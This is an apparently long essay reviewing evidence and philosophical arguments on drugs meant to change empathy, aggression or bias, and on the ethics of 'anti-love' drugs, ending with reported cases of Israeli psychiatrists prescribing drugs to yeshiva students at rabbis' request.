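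Most people can tell whether they have taken MDMA, so some participants may have rated their feelings as stronger because they expected the drug to have that effect. The six studies also came from only two laboratories. Still, feeling increased while accuracy did not, which suggests that MDMA affects one kind of empathy rather than empathy in general.

MDMA increased empathy more for other people's positive emotions than for their negative ones. In a 2014 experiment, Cédric Hysek and colleagues also found that the drug made people worse at recognising fear, anger and sadness in faces. So a person on MDMA may share a friend's happiness more fully but be slower to notice that the friend is afraid. That would be a poor result for anyone who wanted more empathy to respond better to suffering.

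Paracetamol, a common painkiller, may reduce empathy. In 2016, Dominik Mischkowski, Jennifer Crocker and Baldwin Way gave students either paracetamol or a placebo and had them read about other people's injuries and disappointments. The students who took paracetamol thought these people were in less pain than the placebo group did, and they felt less distress and concern for them. The researchers had expected this, because the brain seems to use some of the same processes for feeling pain and for empathising with it.

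In 2019, Mischkowski, Crocker and Way also reported that students on paracetamol took less pleasure in reading about other people's good experiences, although they still recognised that the experiences were pleasant. Like MDMA, paracetamol changed feeling but not understanding, though in the opposite direction. The result also suggests that paracetamol dulls more than pain. But both papers came from one research group and relied on what students said they felt about strangers in short stories. Other laboratories need to repeat the work before anyone concludes that paracetamol makes people noticeably less kind.

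If the finding holds up, though, a great many people are already unintentionally weakening one of their social drives for a few hours at a time. They are unlikely to notice, because a person who feels slightly less concern than usual has nothing to compare it with.

### Serotonin and the reluctance to harm

In 2010, Molly Crockett and colleagues published the experiment that did most to interest ethicists in serotonin. They gave healthy volunteers a single dose of citalopram, an SSRI, and on other days a placebo or a drug that acts mainly on a different signalling chemical. The volunteers then judged moral dilemmas and played another economic game.

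In each dilemma, a person could harm someone to save several others. Some of the harms were direct and physical, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway train from hitting five people. Others were more remote, such as flipping a switch to divert the train towards one person. Citalopram made the volunteers less willing to approve of the direct harms but did not change their judgements about the remote ones.

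In the "ultimatum game", one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects it. If the second player rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Many people turn down a very unequal offer, giving up their small share to punish the person who made it. The volunteers rejected fewer unfair offers on citalopram.

Crockett and colleagues explained both results by a stronger reluctance to harm others. Citalopram might instead have blunted people's emotions, so that an insulting offer no longer made them angry. This could explain the ultimatum game result, but it fits the dilemmas less well. Blunted emotions should make it easier to approve of pushing the man off the bridge, but the volunteers on citalopram found it harder.

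In 2015, Crockett and colleagues tested the idea with real harm by letting volunteers give up money to reduce the number of painful electric shocks that they or a stranger would receive. Those on citalopram gave up almost twice as much per shock as those on placebo, and they paid more to spare both themselves and the stranger. This supports the idea that the drug makes people more averse to harm rather than more altruistic, since greater altruism should have increased only what they paid for the stranger.

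In the 2010 experiment, citalopram had a stronger effect on volunteers who were already high in empathy, so such drugs may do less for callous people. Both experiments also used a single dose, whereas patients take SSRIs for months, and the effects of long-term use can be quite different.

Brain stimulation seems to push some people's judgements in the opposite direction. Dubljević and Racine discuss reports that a weak electric current through the scalp makes people more utilitarian, meaning more willing in these dilemmas to harm one person to save more people. Ethicists have therefore discussed two supposed moral enhancers that would move the same person towards opposite answers. Experiments can measure how far each one shifts a judgement, but they can't establish which shift is an improvement.

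### Racial bias

Propranolol, the blood pressure drug that some researchers have tried on memories of betrayal, is also the main candidate for reducing racial bias. In 2012, Sylvia Terbeck and colleagues, including Savulescu, gave 36 white volunteers either propranolol or a placebo. The volunteers then took a computer test that mixed black and white faces with pleasant and unpleasant words for them to sort. People who sort faster when white faces share a key with pleasant words show what psychologists call implicit bias.

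The placebo group showed this bias on average, and the propranolol group did not. Both groups openly expressed the same attitudes to race. The researchers thought the drug might work by dampening the automatic fear or unease that unfamiliar groups can provoke. The result looked like a first step towards weakening racial aversion, as Douglas had proposed.

With only 18 people in each group, chance could have produced much of the difference. The test may also be a poor guide to how people treat each other. In 2019, Patrick Forscher and colleagues reviewed nearly 500 experiments on changing implicit bias and found little evidence that changing people's scores changes their behaviour. Dubljević and Racine also object that propranolol blunts emotional responses in general. A person who felt less unease about strangers of another race might also feel less warmth towards them.

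### Violent offenders

Researchers can measure aggression by whether people go on to commit violent crimes, which is a more demanding measure than a computer test or a game. *Sertraline to reduce recidivism in impulsive violent offenders (ReINVEST)* (Butler, Akpanekpo and colleagues, 2025) used this measure with 630 men living in the community in Australia, all of whom had at least two convictions for violence and scored high on a questionnaire about impulsiveness.

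The trial was based on the idea that low serotonin activity makes people more prone to impulsive aggression, so an SSRI might reduce it. In a small pilot study, men with histories of violence were less impulsive, less angry and less prone to assault after three months on sertraline. But the pilot had no placebo group, and all the men knew they were taking the drug.

In the full trial, every man first took sertraline for four weeks so the researchers could identify those who reacted badly or would not stay. They then randomly assigned 319 men to continue taking it and 311 to switch to an identical-looking placebo. A year later, they checked court records. Of the men assigned to sertraline, 22.6% had committed a new violent offence that led to a conviction, compared with 22.5% of those assigned to placebo.

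On questionnaires completed about five months into the trial, average impulsiveness scores had fallen by about 18 points with sertraline and 19 with placebo. Anger and irritability scores had fallen by about 25 points in both groups, from a starting level of about 72. Without the placebo group, sertraline would have seemed to work very well, which helps to explain why the pilot had looked so good. Some of the improvement may have come from the support that all the men received, and some was probably statistical, because men chosen for unusually high scores tend to score lower the next time. Fewer than half of the men completed these questionnaires, and those who did may have been the ones who were coping best.

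The main result does not rule out an effect of sertraline on violence. Butler and colleagues had planned for almost all the men to still be taking their tablets regularly at the end of the year, but only about a quarter were. The confidence interval for the relative risk runs from 0.75 to 1.34, so the drug could have reduced violent offending by a quarter or increased it by a third. However, even the men who took their tablets most regularly showed no reduction in violent offending. A drug against impulsiveness will also be of limited use if most impulsive men soon stop taking it, whatever it does for those who continue.

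By contrast, after two years, 28.2% of the sertraline group had committed a domestic violence offence, compared with 35.7% of the placebo group (relative risk 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.99). Butler and colleagues suggest that domestic violence may depend more on heated emotion, which sertraline could calm. However, they had not planned the two-year analysis in advance, and the difference was not statistically significant in the planned analysis at one year.

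"Domestic violence" also legally included breaking a protective order and damaging property, and only about half of the domestic violence offences also counted as violent offences. Overall violence did not fall, so the men on sertraline may have broken fewer orders without hitting anyone less often. Some may have been drinking less. At five months, 37% of those on sertraline who answered the question reported using alcohol, compared with 49% on placebo.

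The trial may contain better evidence for human contact than for the drug. Men in both groups had weekly phone calls, regular meetings with mental health nurses and a 24-hour crisis line. Staff also helped them find housing and sometimes went to court with them. *Structured psychiatric care and psychosocial support during placebo participation* (Akpanekpo, Knight and colleagues, 2026) later compared the placebo group with men who had begun the four-week introduction but left before random assignment. After adjusting for differences such as criminal history, it estimated that the placebo group committed 0.19 fewer violent offences and 0.37 fewer domestic violence offences per man over a year.

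This comparison was not randomised. Many of the men who left had lost contact with the staff, and men who cannot keep appointments may have other problems that make them more likely to offend. Akpanekpo and colleagues adjusted only for the problems they could measure. Their study still provides some evidence that the support reduced violence, whereas there is no such evidence for the sertraline.

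Other drug treatments for aggression target a disorder that may contribute to it. *Moral Neuroenhancement* describes research on methylphenidate, a stimulant, in violent criminals with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) as more realistic than most laboratory work on morality. But in 2023, Philip Asherson and colleagues reported that eight weeks of methylphenidate did no better than placebo at reducing symptoms or improving behaviour in a trial of 200 young male prisoners with ADHD.

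The evidence on brain stimulation is further from real violence. In 2018, Olivia Choy and colleagues passed a weak current through the front of the brain in some of their 81 healthy volunteers and gave the others a sham treatment. The next day, those who had received the current said they would be less likely to commit the assaults described in two short stories. They were predicting their own behaviour in situations that most of them would never face. Dubljević and Racine found no evidence that deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes, affects moral behaviour.

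### From a test score to a trait

A compassionate or violent person tends to feel and act that way over years and in many kinds of situation. Most of the experiments above measured one response, on one afternoon, to people the volunteers would never meet. To show that a drug had changed a trait, researchers would have to give it for months, test people in several settings, and ask the people they live with whether they had changed. ReINVEST came closest to this, and it found no effect on its main outcome.

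Duration is a particular problem for MDMA. Its effect on empathy lasts for hours, and the experiments tested only single doses, so we can't tell from them whether regular users would keep responding in the same way. A person might also learn something lasting from a few hours of stronger feeling, for example by making up with a brother, but that would change the relationship and might leave the person's general capacity for empathy the same as before.

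The same motive can also produce different behaviour in different settings. Someone who has become more trusting will do well among honest people but lose money among cheats. *Moral Neuroenhancement* therefore argues that turning a single capacity up or down is an unreliable way to improve a person, and that it would be more useful to improve the ability to feel empathy when the situation calls for it and hold it back when it does not. No drug discussed here has been shown to do that.

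Drugs also tend to alter several traits at once. Dubljević and Racine point out that amphetamines, which some writers have proposed to help people act on their good intentions, increase motivation for all behaviour, including bad behaviour. Even a narrower drug would have side effects on character, because moral and mental abilities depend on each other. Pavarini, McKeown and Singh (2018), in *Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou*, give the example of a longer attention span, which seems unrelated to morality but can improve how a person treats others. A man who listens for longer may seem more compassionate to his wife when only his concentration has changed.

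## When is it right to take a drug to stop loving someone?

Philosophers who defend anti-love drugs usually start with a person who has decided to leave a harmful relationship but struggles to do so because they still love their partner. Since no existing drug ends love for a particular person, they argue about an imagined drug that would. It is hard to tell such a person apart from someone who still wants the love, or who only wants to be rid of it for the moment.

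### Bonnie and Rob

Bonnie was a Canadian newlywed who told her story to the journalist Susan McClelland in 2006. Early in the marriage, her husband Rob hit her in the face while wearing heavy rings on every finger, then bent her hands back until a finger broke. A few hours later he cried and apologised. She loved him and believed that it wouldn't happen again. For the next two months, he abused her constantly. He punched and kicked her, dislocated her shoulder several times, and held her by the ankles and banged her head against the floor. Part of her wanted to leave, but Rob would show such remorse that she forgot her own pain and, she said, would "fall in love with him all over again".

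Earp and colleagues use Bonnie's case to work out when an anti-love drug would be justified. They arrive at four conditions:

1. The love is clearly harmful and needs to end one way or another.
2. The person would conceivably want to use the drug, so nobody would have to force it on them.
3. The drug would help the person follow their higher-order goals instead of their lower-order feelings.
4. The person might not be psychologically able to overcome the feelings without it.

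Earp and colleagues think the case for the drug is strongest when all four conditions hold, and that withholding it then could be inhumane. They extend the argument to people with unwanted sexual desires for children, married people who are unwillingly falling in love with someone else, and people driven to despair by hopeless love. They are much more cautious about same-sex and intercaste love, where the harm comes from other people's attitudes.

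Bonnie doesn't fit the conditions as well as she seems to, because she talks about wanting to leave Rob, not about wanting to stop loving him. She still meets the consent condition, but only because it requires just that she would "conceivably" want the drug, which is true of almost anyone. A doctor would need an actual request. The woman in the internet support group is a better example because she wanted the love itself to end.

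Fear as well as love kept Bonnie in the marriage. She says Rob kept her "in a constant state of terror", and a woman who no longer loves a violent husband may still be afraid to leave him. In *Chemical Breakups*, Earp considers using a drug only together with "appropriate psychosocial measures". For Bonnie, these would have to include somewhere safe to go.

### Must everything else have failed?

Earp and colleagues added the necessity condition to answer the objection that someone who wants to stop loving a person can first try other methods, such as moving away, deleting old emails, dwelling on the person's faults and looking less at their pictures on Facebook. They agree that people should normally try such methods first. These methods are probably safer than drugs, and they give people more chance to deal with whatever led them into the relationship.

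But Earp and colleagues wonder whether their standard is too strict. Suppose a man could get over a harmful love without a drug, but only through long and severe suffering that he doubts would teach him anything. Strictly speaking, the drug is unnecessary, yet it seems harsh to forbid it. They decline to say how much suffering would justify taking the drug, but they think Bonnie would have been justified long before Rob banged her head against the floor.

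Requiring necessity is also a problem because nobody can know that ordinary methods will fail without trying them, and each failed attempt could mean another injury for Bonnie.

Lopez-Cantero (2020), in *Love by (Someone Else's) Choice*, quotes revised conditions from Earp and Savulescu's 2020 book. Under these conditions, the drug may be justified if the person could overcome the feelings without it only by bearing an extraordinary burden, psychological or otherwise, that they reasonably judge unacceptable. This is a better test because it depends on how heavy the burden would be, rather than on whether success is possible, and it lets the person who would bear the burden judge it.

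The revised conditions also require the feelings to be undesirable both objectively and in the person's own view. Lopez-Cantero sees a tension between the objective requirement and Earp and Savulescu's view that a good life differs from person to person and that each person should decide what it contains. She therefore reads the condition as requiring only that the feelings be undesirable in the person's own view. But on that reading, anyone who disliked their own love would meet the condition, however harmless the love was.

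### People who do not want to stop

Some people in violent relationships do not want to leave. Earp and colleagues describe a woman who has come to see the violence as justified or even meaningful, perhaps as a way of coping with it. Another might think some violence is worth putting up with for what else she values in the relationship. Neither would choose the drug, so someone else would have to force it on her. The same is true of a follower who loves a cult leader, because the love may seem entirely good to the follower even though friends and family see the danger.

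Overriding a person's choice for their own good is easier to defend if something has impaired their ability to choose. Philosophers call this "soft paternalism", and even John Stuart Mill, a defender of individual liberty, accepted a version of it. Earp and colleagues suggest that love might sometimes impair this ability, and they cite Donatella Marazziti's conclusion that being in love "literally induces a state which is not normal". This is weak support, because Marazziti's blood tests did not measure anyone's ability to make decisions. Also, if love did take that ability away, infatuated couples could not validly agree to marry.

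Earp and colleagues would want very strong evidence of incapacity and a risk of serious harm before anyone intervened, and they warn against assuming that we know other people's interests better than those people do. But they do not settle whether a forced intervention could ever include drugs. At one point they limit intervention in these cases to traditional methods, while their conclusion says only that "intervention might be justified". According to Lopez-Cantero, Earp and Savulescu say in their 2020 book that giving anyone an anti-love drug without informed consent should be a crime, but also that serious and persistent abuse might justify overruling a victim's decision. They add that it would be more appropriate to treat the abuser.

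Bonnie has conflicting desires, so whatever she does will frustrate one of them. The cult follower may have no such conflict. If her family gave her the drug by force, she might thank them afterwards, but her thanks would prove little, because the drug would have removed the attachment that made her object.

### Tying oneself to the mast

Bernard Long, a legal scholar at University College Cork, defends anti-love drugs as a way for people to keep their resolutions. Long begins with weakness of will, which Greek philosophers called *akrasia*. A person shows it by resolving, for reasons they accept, not to do something and then doing it anyway.

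Weakness of will involves abandoning a resolution, which is an intention meant to withstand temptations the person can foresee. Someone who goes to a restaurant determined to eat a salad and then orders a burger has been weak, while someone who switches from one pizza to another has merely changed their mind. Long argues that a decision to end a relationship can be a resolution, because people who leave a partner usually know that they will be lonely and tempted to go back.

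Some philosophers deny that anyone can knowingly act against their better judgement. On their view, someone who returns to a former partner must think, at that moment, that returning is best. Long answers with an example that Nick Heather and Gabriel Segal use to explain addiction. A smoker who is trying to quit has a reason to smoke, because he would enjoy it now. But he has a more complete reason not to smoke, which already takes that enjoyment into account. If he lights a cigarette, he is acting on a reason he has already weighed and found insufficient. In the same way, a woman who goes back to a man may truly love him and still be acting against her judgement of the relationship as a whole.

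Precommitment means acting now to make one's later conduct fit one's present preference. The classic example is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens but knew that their song would lure him to ruin. He blocked his sailors' ears with wax and had them tie him to the mast, with orders not to release him even if he begged. Problem gamblers do something similar when they sign agreements that bar them from gambling. Disulfiram, a drug for alcohol dependence, leaves people able to drink but makes them feel ill if they do.

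Ulysses still longs for the Sirens while he is tied up, and a person on disulfiram still craves alcohol. An anti-love drug would act earlier, by keeping the person from wanting to go back. Long concludes that this does not make the drug ethically different, because lacking the desire fits the person's own earlier decision.

Ulysses can protest, and his sailors can untie him when the danger has passed. A drinker who comes to regret taking disulfiram can stop. But someone who takes an anti-love drug and loses both the love and the wish to return has little reason to reconsider, even if the decision was a mistake. The drug would be kinder than the ropes, though, because the person would not have to spend months struggling with the wish to return.

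### Does the present self have the right?

The bioethicist Dan Brock objects that precommitment is a "tyranny of the present". He argues that autonomy includes the freedom to revise one's idea of a good life and act on it, and that binding one's future self takes away some of this freedom. He limits his objection to cases where the later self's decision-making is sound.

Long replies that weakness of will itself threatens autonomy, because a person who cannot keep to their own plans is not in control of their own life. If precommitment risks a tyranny of the present, he says, forbidding it would promote "an anarchy of the self". He also points out that ordinary choices close off future ones all the time. For example, a man too cowardly to ask someone on a date may permanently lose the chance to marry them.

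The example of the date is only a loose parallel. The timid man loses an opportunity but can still regret it. Someone who takes an anti-love drug can still call their former partner, but loses the desire that would make the opportunity worth having. The drug leaves the later self freer to act than Ulysses was, but does more to determine what that self wants.

Long's point about steering is stronger, but it may not conflict with Brock's view. If going back is weakness of will, the later decision is arguably flawed, and Brock's objection does not apply. It does apply if the person has calmly reconsidered and now sees the relationship differently, and then Long's defence no longer applies. They agree about more cases than they seem to, and their remaining disagreement is about how to classify a particular change of heart.

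Mill supplies another objection, even though he accepted soft paternalism. In *Principles of Political Economy*, he argued that people are usually the best judges of their own interests because they judge from experience, but not when they decide "irrevocably now" what will be best for them at some distant time. Applied to love, the objection is that people know more later. On the day of a break-up, a woman knows what was wrong with the relationship, but six months later she also knows how empty her life is without her partner.

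Long replies that people do not become steadily wiser as they gather information. They tend to give too much weight to recent events, so six months later the loneliness may be vivid and the reasons for leaving may have faded. But this bias can distort the earlier decision too, as when a woman breaks up the morning after a terrible argument. The bias is therefore a reason to distrust decisions made in the heat of the moment, whether the earlier or the later self makes them.

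Mill's objection also applies more strongly to some people than to others. The woman in the support group already knew how much she missed her former partner, so she was the better-informed later self, and she still wanted the feeling to stop. Bonnie had not yet lived without Rob, but she knew well what living with him was like. Mill was objecting to irrevocable decisions, so a drug that wore off after a few months would answer much of his objection.

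Long himself gives the case that is most awkward for his argument. Brett has a generally happy relationship with Tiffany until she does something serious but forgivable. In his anger, he ends the relationship and takes an anti-love drug to make sure he doesn't go back. If he had thought about it honestly, he would have judged that he should stay. The drug keeps his better judgement from reversing a decision he made on a passing impulse.

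Brett's anger would normally have faded, and his love for Tiffany might have helped him forgive her. The drug removes his love but leaves the grievance. Long concludes that anti-love drugs are acceptable in principle but that someone should control access to them.

### Would the change be authentic?

An old worry about drugs that alter feelings is that the new feelings are not really the person's own. The US President's Council on Bioethics warned of "undermining our true identity" in a 2003 report that discussed drugs to dull painful memories. Long replies that the resolution to leave and the longing to return both come from the person, and that an anti-love drug would only strengthen one against the other, without adding a foreign desire.

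If someone takes the drug because they want to stop loving a person, they are acting on their own wish, which is a good answer to the charge that the drug would impose a decision from outside. But if the longing is just as much their own, the drug also removes something authentic, so we can't use authenticity to choose between the wish and the longing.

The most detailed argument about authenticity concerns drugs that create or sustain love. In *Love Troubles*, Nyholm argues that people want love for its own sake, not only because it makes them healthier or happier. He asks readers to imagine discovering that their partner has needed a drug to stay attached to them, and he expects most people would be disappointed. Nyholm (2024) defends the argument in *More love troubles*. He thinks people hope for a partner whose care comes from the partner's own disposition, is directed at them in particular,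 and would survive a change of job or hairstyle.

Hichem Naar, another philosopher, replies that love always has outside help. Dancing, soft lighting and weekends away encourage people to love each other, and nobody thinks this makes their love less valuable. Naar accepts a drug that encourages love but would not want one that directly produced joy whenever his partner saw him.

Herissone-Kelly, in *Controlling Love*, worries more about the kind of control drugs would give people over love than about the amount. On this view, love should rest on genuine reasons, such as two people's real compatibility, and someone who had taken a love drug could never be sure that theirs did.

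Neither Nyholm nor Herissone-Kelly means these arguments to apply to anti-love drugs, and the arguments do not transfer easily. Once a drug has ended a person's love, no love remains to be real or fake. And if feelings should rest on genuine reasons, Bonnie has excellent reasons to stop loving Rob, and the drug would bring her feelings into line with them. The same standard would count against the drug for Brett, whose reasons were poor.

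*Love and Cause* argues that drugs that promote love are a problem only if they largely take over the beloved's role in causing it. A drug that removes psychological obstacles to seeing the other person "as they really are" does not spoil the love. The same distinction is useful for drugs that end love. When Rob cries, Bonnie forgets what he has done to her, so a drug that helped her remember it while he cried would give her a truer view of him. If she then stopped loving him, Rob would be the cause. The drug that Long imagines is cruder, because it would end her love whether or not she saw Rob clearly.

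Some philosophers try to avoid the problem by denying that an attachment like Bonnie's is love. In *Is there such a thing as a love drug?*, Earp and Savulescu report Andrew McGee's view that people would worry less about authenticity if writers separated love from "unhealthy or treatable obsessions". Earp and colleagues answer that a new label does not change the moral question. Bonnie herself also calls it love. If outsiders may overrule her, they may also overrule people whose relationships they merely dislike.

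### What heartbreak can teach

Another objection is that people learn from getting over someone, and a drug would deprive them of the lesson. *How to Walk Away* (Blog of the APA, 2026) argues that breaking up well is not simply a matter of minimizing suffering. Critics of enhancement tend to believe that suffering brings understanding, while defenders reply that it often brings nothing and sometimes crushes people.

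Lopez-Cantero and Archer (2020) argue in *Lost without you* that partners take up each other's interests and come to see themselves partly through each other's eyes. Someone who falls out of love therefore loses a point of reference and may no longer be sure who they are. They may learn from this disorientation by asking which changes they were glad of and which they made only to please the other person.

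Lopez-Cantero and Archer's main example is the novelist Kate Christensen, who wrote to her former husband to explain, partly to herself, why she was leaving. She realised she had tried to become the person he wanted, and the marriage had come to feel like "a cult of two". She resolved to find someone who would not try to change her. Lopez-Cantero and Archer think such insights can protect people in later relationships and make women, in particular, more aware of the social expectations that encourage them to give way. They therefore advise against hurrying people through the confusion of falling out of love, for example by urging them to find someone new.

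Christensen's letter shows that a person can learn from the end of love, but not that most people do, or that the pain taught her. She may have learned by thinking carefully, which she could have done in less distress. The woman in the support group reported no new understanding after ten months of heartbreak.

A drug might not remove the disorientation either. Lopez-Cantero and Archer attribute it to losing someone who helped shape one's picture of oneself, and that loss would happen however the love ended. The greater risk is that a person who suddenly felt nothing would not bother to ask what had gone wrong. Christensen lay awake for hours wondering why she was leaving. Counselling might partly make up for this, but only if the person still cared what had gone wrong.

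Part of Lopez-Cantero and Archer's argument supports the drug. They describe "subsuming" relationships, in which one partner gives up too much of their autonomy to the other. Falling out of love frees that partner from the other's influence, so they can act on their own values again. For someone like Bonnie, this freedom is urgent, and she could do her learning afterwards. Christopher Grau, a philosopher who has written about erasing memories of past relationships, accepts that people may have some duty to face painful truths. But he thinks that severe trauma can outweigh this duty, and that refusing relief would then be cruel.

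### Should anyone control love?

Nyholm argues that treating love as a medical matter is a mistake in itself, because it turns something we value for its own sake into a means to health and happiness. Earp, Sandberg and Savulescu reply in *The Medicalization of Love* that people have not always valued love this way. Many societies regarded it with suspicion, and medieval Europeans thought it almost indecent to love a spouse too ardently. They also compare love with happiness, which most people value for its own sake but doctors still try to restore with antidepressants.

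A simpler reply for anti-love drugs is that something can be valuable in itself and still do too much harm to be worth keeping. Even if Bonnie's love for Rob has some value of its own, that does not mean she should risk her life to keep it.

Michael Hauskeller, a philosopher wary of enhancement, poses a dilemma for defenders of love drugs. If the drugs work well, they will let some people control whom others love, a more effective form of social control than any before. If the drugs have only a mild effect, people might as well keep using wine, chocolate and counselling.

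Earp and colleagues reply that a drug can affect people more than chocolate does without controlling their minds. Some marriage therapists gave couples MDMA until the 1980s, apparently with good results in many cases and without taking away anyone's self-control. Such drugs could be misused, but so could deep brain stimulation, which doctors use to treat Parkinson's disease, and they think the right response is strict regulation instead of a ban. They add that common medicines such as antidepressants and the contraceptive pill probably affect relationships already, so keeping drugs out of love is no longer an option.

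The point about the middle ground works better for drugs that support love than for drugs that end it. A couple in therapy may need only a gentle push, but Earp and colleagues justify anti-love drugs by pointing to people for whom gentler methods do not work. A drug strong enough to end Bonnie's love for Rob would also be strong enough for a controlling family to use on a daughter. The case for anti-love drugs therefore depends more on regulation and real consent.

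### Which desire is the better judgement?

Long's defence works only if the decision to leave is the person's better judgement and the desire to return is the lapse. He admits that this is hard to establish, because other people cannot see how someone's desires are ranked and the person cannot reliably report it. The decision to bind oneself is also not always the wiser one. Long takes an example from Jon Elster, a social theorist who has written on precommitment. Out of infatuation, a person might agree to a "covenant marriage", which is harder to dissolve than an ordinary one, and then find that it makes it harder to get a well-considered divorce from an unfaithful spouse.

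Lopez-Cantero questions a more basic assumption, which Earp and Savulescu share with Harry Frankfurt and many other philosophers, that a person's higher-order desires express what they really want. She argues that love changes higher-order desires too. She imagines Pedro, who looked down on rock climbing until he fell in love with Ingrid, a keen climber. He went along for her sake, and climbing gradually became part of his own idea of a good life. Nobody forced him, but he also didn't discover a wish he had always had. If Ingrid later persuaded him to take a drug to save their marriage, it would be hard to say whose wish he was following.

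Such influence is usually harmless, but Lopez-Cantero imagines Claire, who is in the same kind of violent relationship as Bonnie. Claire's partner, Carl, persuades her to take a drug that replaces her wish to leave with a wish to stay. She now loves Carl and is glad to love him, so her desires are in harmony, just as Bonnie's would be after an anti-love drug. If harmony were all that mattered, the two drugs would be equally good.

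Earp and Savulescu could say that Carl put Claire under pressure, so her consent was not free. Lopez-Cantero replies that this is hard to reconcile with their reluctance to overrule people who choose to stay with an abuser. She prefers to ask whether a person has the skills that autonomy requires, such as questioning what they are told, imagining alternatives and defending their own point of view. Carl's treatment of Claire weakens these skills, which is a reason to distrust her choice even if she sincerely endorses it. Lopez-Cantero does not reject anti-love drugs, and she thinks they could help Bonnie if they worked.

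Someone would still have to apply such a test. Long suggests making the drugs available only on prescription, or involving an "enhancement counsellor", a role the philosopher Emma Gordon has proposed. Nyholm describes the counsellor as a trained professional who helps people work out, among other things, whether a change fits values they would endorse on reflection.

A counsellor could probably help Brett just by asking him to come back in a month. The woman in the support group would easily pass that test, since her wish to be over her former partner had already lasted most of a year. Bonnie's case would be difficult because her wish to leave faded whenever Rob was kind to her. On a good day, she might have sincerely told the counsellor that she loved her husband and wanted to stay.

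A counsellor who listened only for the steadier or more considered desire might therefore have sent Bonnie home. We are confident that her wish to leave was the better judgement mainly because Rob was breaking her bones. If so, the argument depends mostly on the harm and very little on how her desires are ranked. That is not a serious problem in Bonnie's case, since hardly anyone would dispute the harm. It becomes one when a love is merely unhappy or unwise, because the counsellor would have to rely on someone's opinion of what a good relationship is.

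## What if the wish to lose an attachment comes from social pressure?

In the United States in the 1950s, many counsellors would have judged any love between a black and a white person harmful. Earp and colleagues accept that "interracial love" would then have been listed as dangerous, just as some conservative religious groups would list same-sex love today and some people in India would list love between castes. Such lovers can suffer badly, because their families may disown or attack them. But the relatives inflict this suffering to punish the love, and it would stop if the relatives changed their minds.

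Bonnie's case was different, because Rob hit her regardless of what anyone else thought of the marriage. A couple from different castes who took an anti-love drug would escape their relatives' anger, but they would also give the relatives what they wanted and show other families that threats work.

Earp and colleagues think society should change the norms over time and leave the couple's feelings alone. But people in love today cannot wait for the caste system to end. If someone's suffering is severe enough, Earp and colleagues would sometimes permit a drug even when unjust pressure is its only cause, provided that the person asks for the drug autonomously and nobody forces it on them.

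Moving away would often be better than taking a drug, since it would end the pressure without ending the love. The case for a drug is therefore strongest for people who cannot leave, but their requests are also the least likely to be freely made.

### Faith and same-sex attraction

Earp and colleagues write most about a religious man who believes his attraction to men is damaging his relationship with God. No existing drug would make him heterosexual, which means much of this debate is about a hypothetical treatment.

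They call attempts to repress healthy sexual feelings "seriously misguided", and immoral if inflicted on another person, especially a child. They think other people should feel free to talk the man out of his plan, particularly if it seems to come from social pressure or ignorance. But if he is a competent adult and still wants the treatment after careful thought, they would defer to him. They add that it would be very hard to show that being religious is enough to make him incompetent.

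They apply the same rule in reverse. If a woman who is happy as a lesbian unexpectedly falls in love with a man, she may take a drug to stop loving him. The rule treats both cases the same way, but few communities punish lesbians for loving men, so nearly all the requests would be to lose same-sex love.

The psychologist Douglas Haldeman wrote in 1994 that it is no surprise if many gay people want to become heterosexual when government, schools, the military and organised religion all devalue them. He argued that psychologists should therefore look for "what reverses prejudice, not what reverses sexual orientation". A therapist following this advice would help the man recognise the stigma he has absorbed from his family, school and workplace, and reconcile his sexuality with his faith.

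Easing the conflict without removing the attachment may be more feasible than it sounds. *'He Should Party a Little Less'*, a study based on interviews with Orthodox Jewish psychotherapists in Israel, found that some simply repeat religious norms to their gay clients. Others help a man acknowledge his homosexuality in private while concealing it in public, or use distinctions in religious law that let two men live together if they abstain from intercourse. These compromises are uncomfortable, but they don't require the man to stop loving men.

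According to Ynetnews' *Dozens of Orthodox rabbis issue ban on gay conversion therapy*, the rabbis behind the ban still uphold the biblical prohibition on sex between men, but call on communities to accept people attracted to their own sex. A man who thinks his religion requires him to lose the attraction may therefore be seeking a change that some of its authorities do not require.

Kristina Gupta, a gender theorist, questions the idea that a drug would violate a person's true sexuality. She argues that gender and sexuality are states of "becoming" that internal and external factors produce together, rather than "fixed internal essences." She says that rejecting orientation-changing technology in advance would mean treating sexual orientation as natural and fixed. Earp and colleagues use this argument to support an adult's freedom to change.

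But Gupta's view does not show that the man should change. If outside influences help shape his attraction, they also help shape his wish to lose it. Gupta has warned that the expectation of monogamy could push people in non-monogamous relationships towards such drugs.

Haldeman and Earp et al. are partly answering different questions. Haldeman asks what psychologists should study and offer, while Earp et al. ask what one adult may choose. A man could have a right to take a drug that no profession ought to promote. But in practice he needs someone to prescribe it, and some psychiatrists in Israel have already had to decide whether to.

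### Drugs at the request of rabbis

In April 2012, the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* reported that psychiatrists were giving drugs to students at ultra-Orthodox yeshivas, or religious academies, at the request of rabbis and marriage counsellors. The drugs were meant to suppress sexual feelings that broke religious rules. One psychiatrist, Omer Bonne of Hadassah University Hospital in Jerusalem, defended prescribing them in some of these cases.

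In *"Treating" homosexuality in minors*, Earp quotes Bonne's explanation. When Bonne was young, he refused to treat homosexuality or masturbation because neither is a medical problem. Over the years, he saw that religious patients "suffer terribly" from the conflict between their urges and their society, and that some became depressed. He then became willing to prescribe drugs that block the urges. Haaretz's *Psychiatric drugs become talk of the ultra-Orthodox community* (2012) adds that he would give SSRIs for this purpose even to students who were not yet depressed, partly to prevent depression.

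Avinoam Reches, who chaired the Israel Medical Association's ethics committee, replied that a doctor must serve only the patient, not the needs of a social network. He accused some doctors of helping rabbis to "fashion the desires and behavior of an individual". Bonne said he acted on purely professional grounds.

A suffering adult who came to Bonne alone and asked for help would resemble the religious man whom Earp and colleagues would allow to decide for himself. But many of the patients in the press reports were in a very different position. Bonne and other psychiatrists confirmed to Haaretz that rabbis or yeshiva supervisors accompanied some patients and stayed for the examination. Another psychiatrist described a young man whose supervisor had taken him to a doctor at someone else's expense. The young man left with antipsychotics and antidepressants, and said the doctor had not told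 him what they were for but had hinted that not taking them would be very dangerous.

Later reports suggest that the practice continued. Joffre, in *LGBTQ+ groups against chemical castration in hassidic communities*, describes a 2019 television investigation that sent undercover ultra-Orthodox men with hidden cameras to psychiatrists. One doctor made a diagnosis and wrote a prescription without the patient in the room. A former student, Kobi Winberg, told the programme that he took psychiatric pills from age nine to 15 and that "they gave it to me by force". A former educator said the aim was to get boys through three or four years of yeshiva, after which the community would marry them off.

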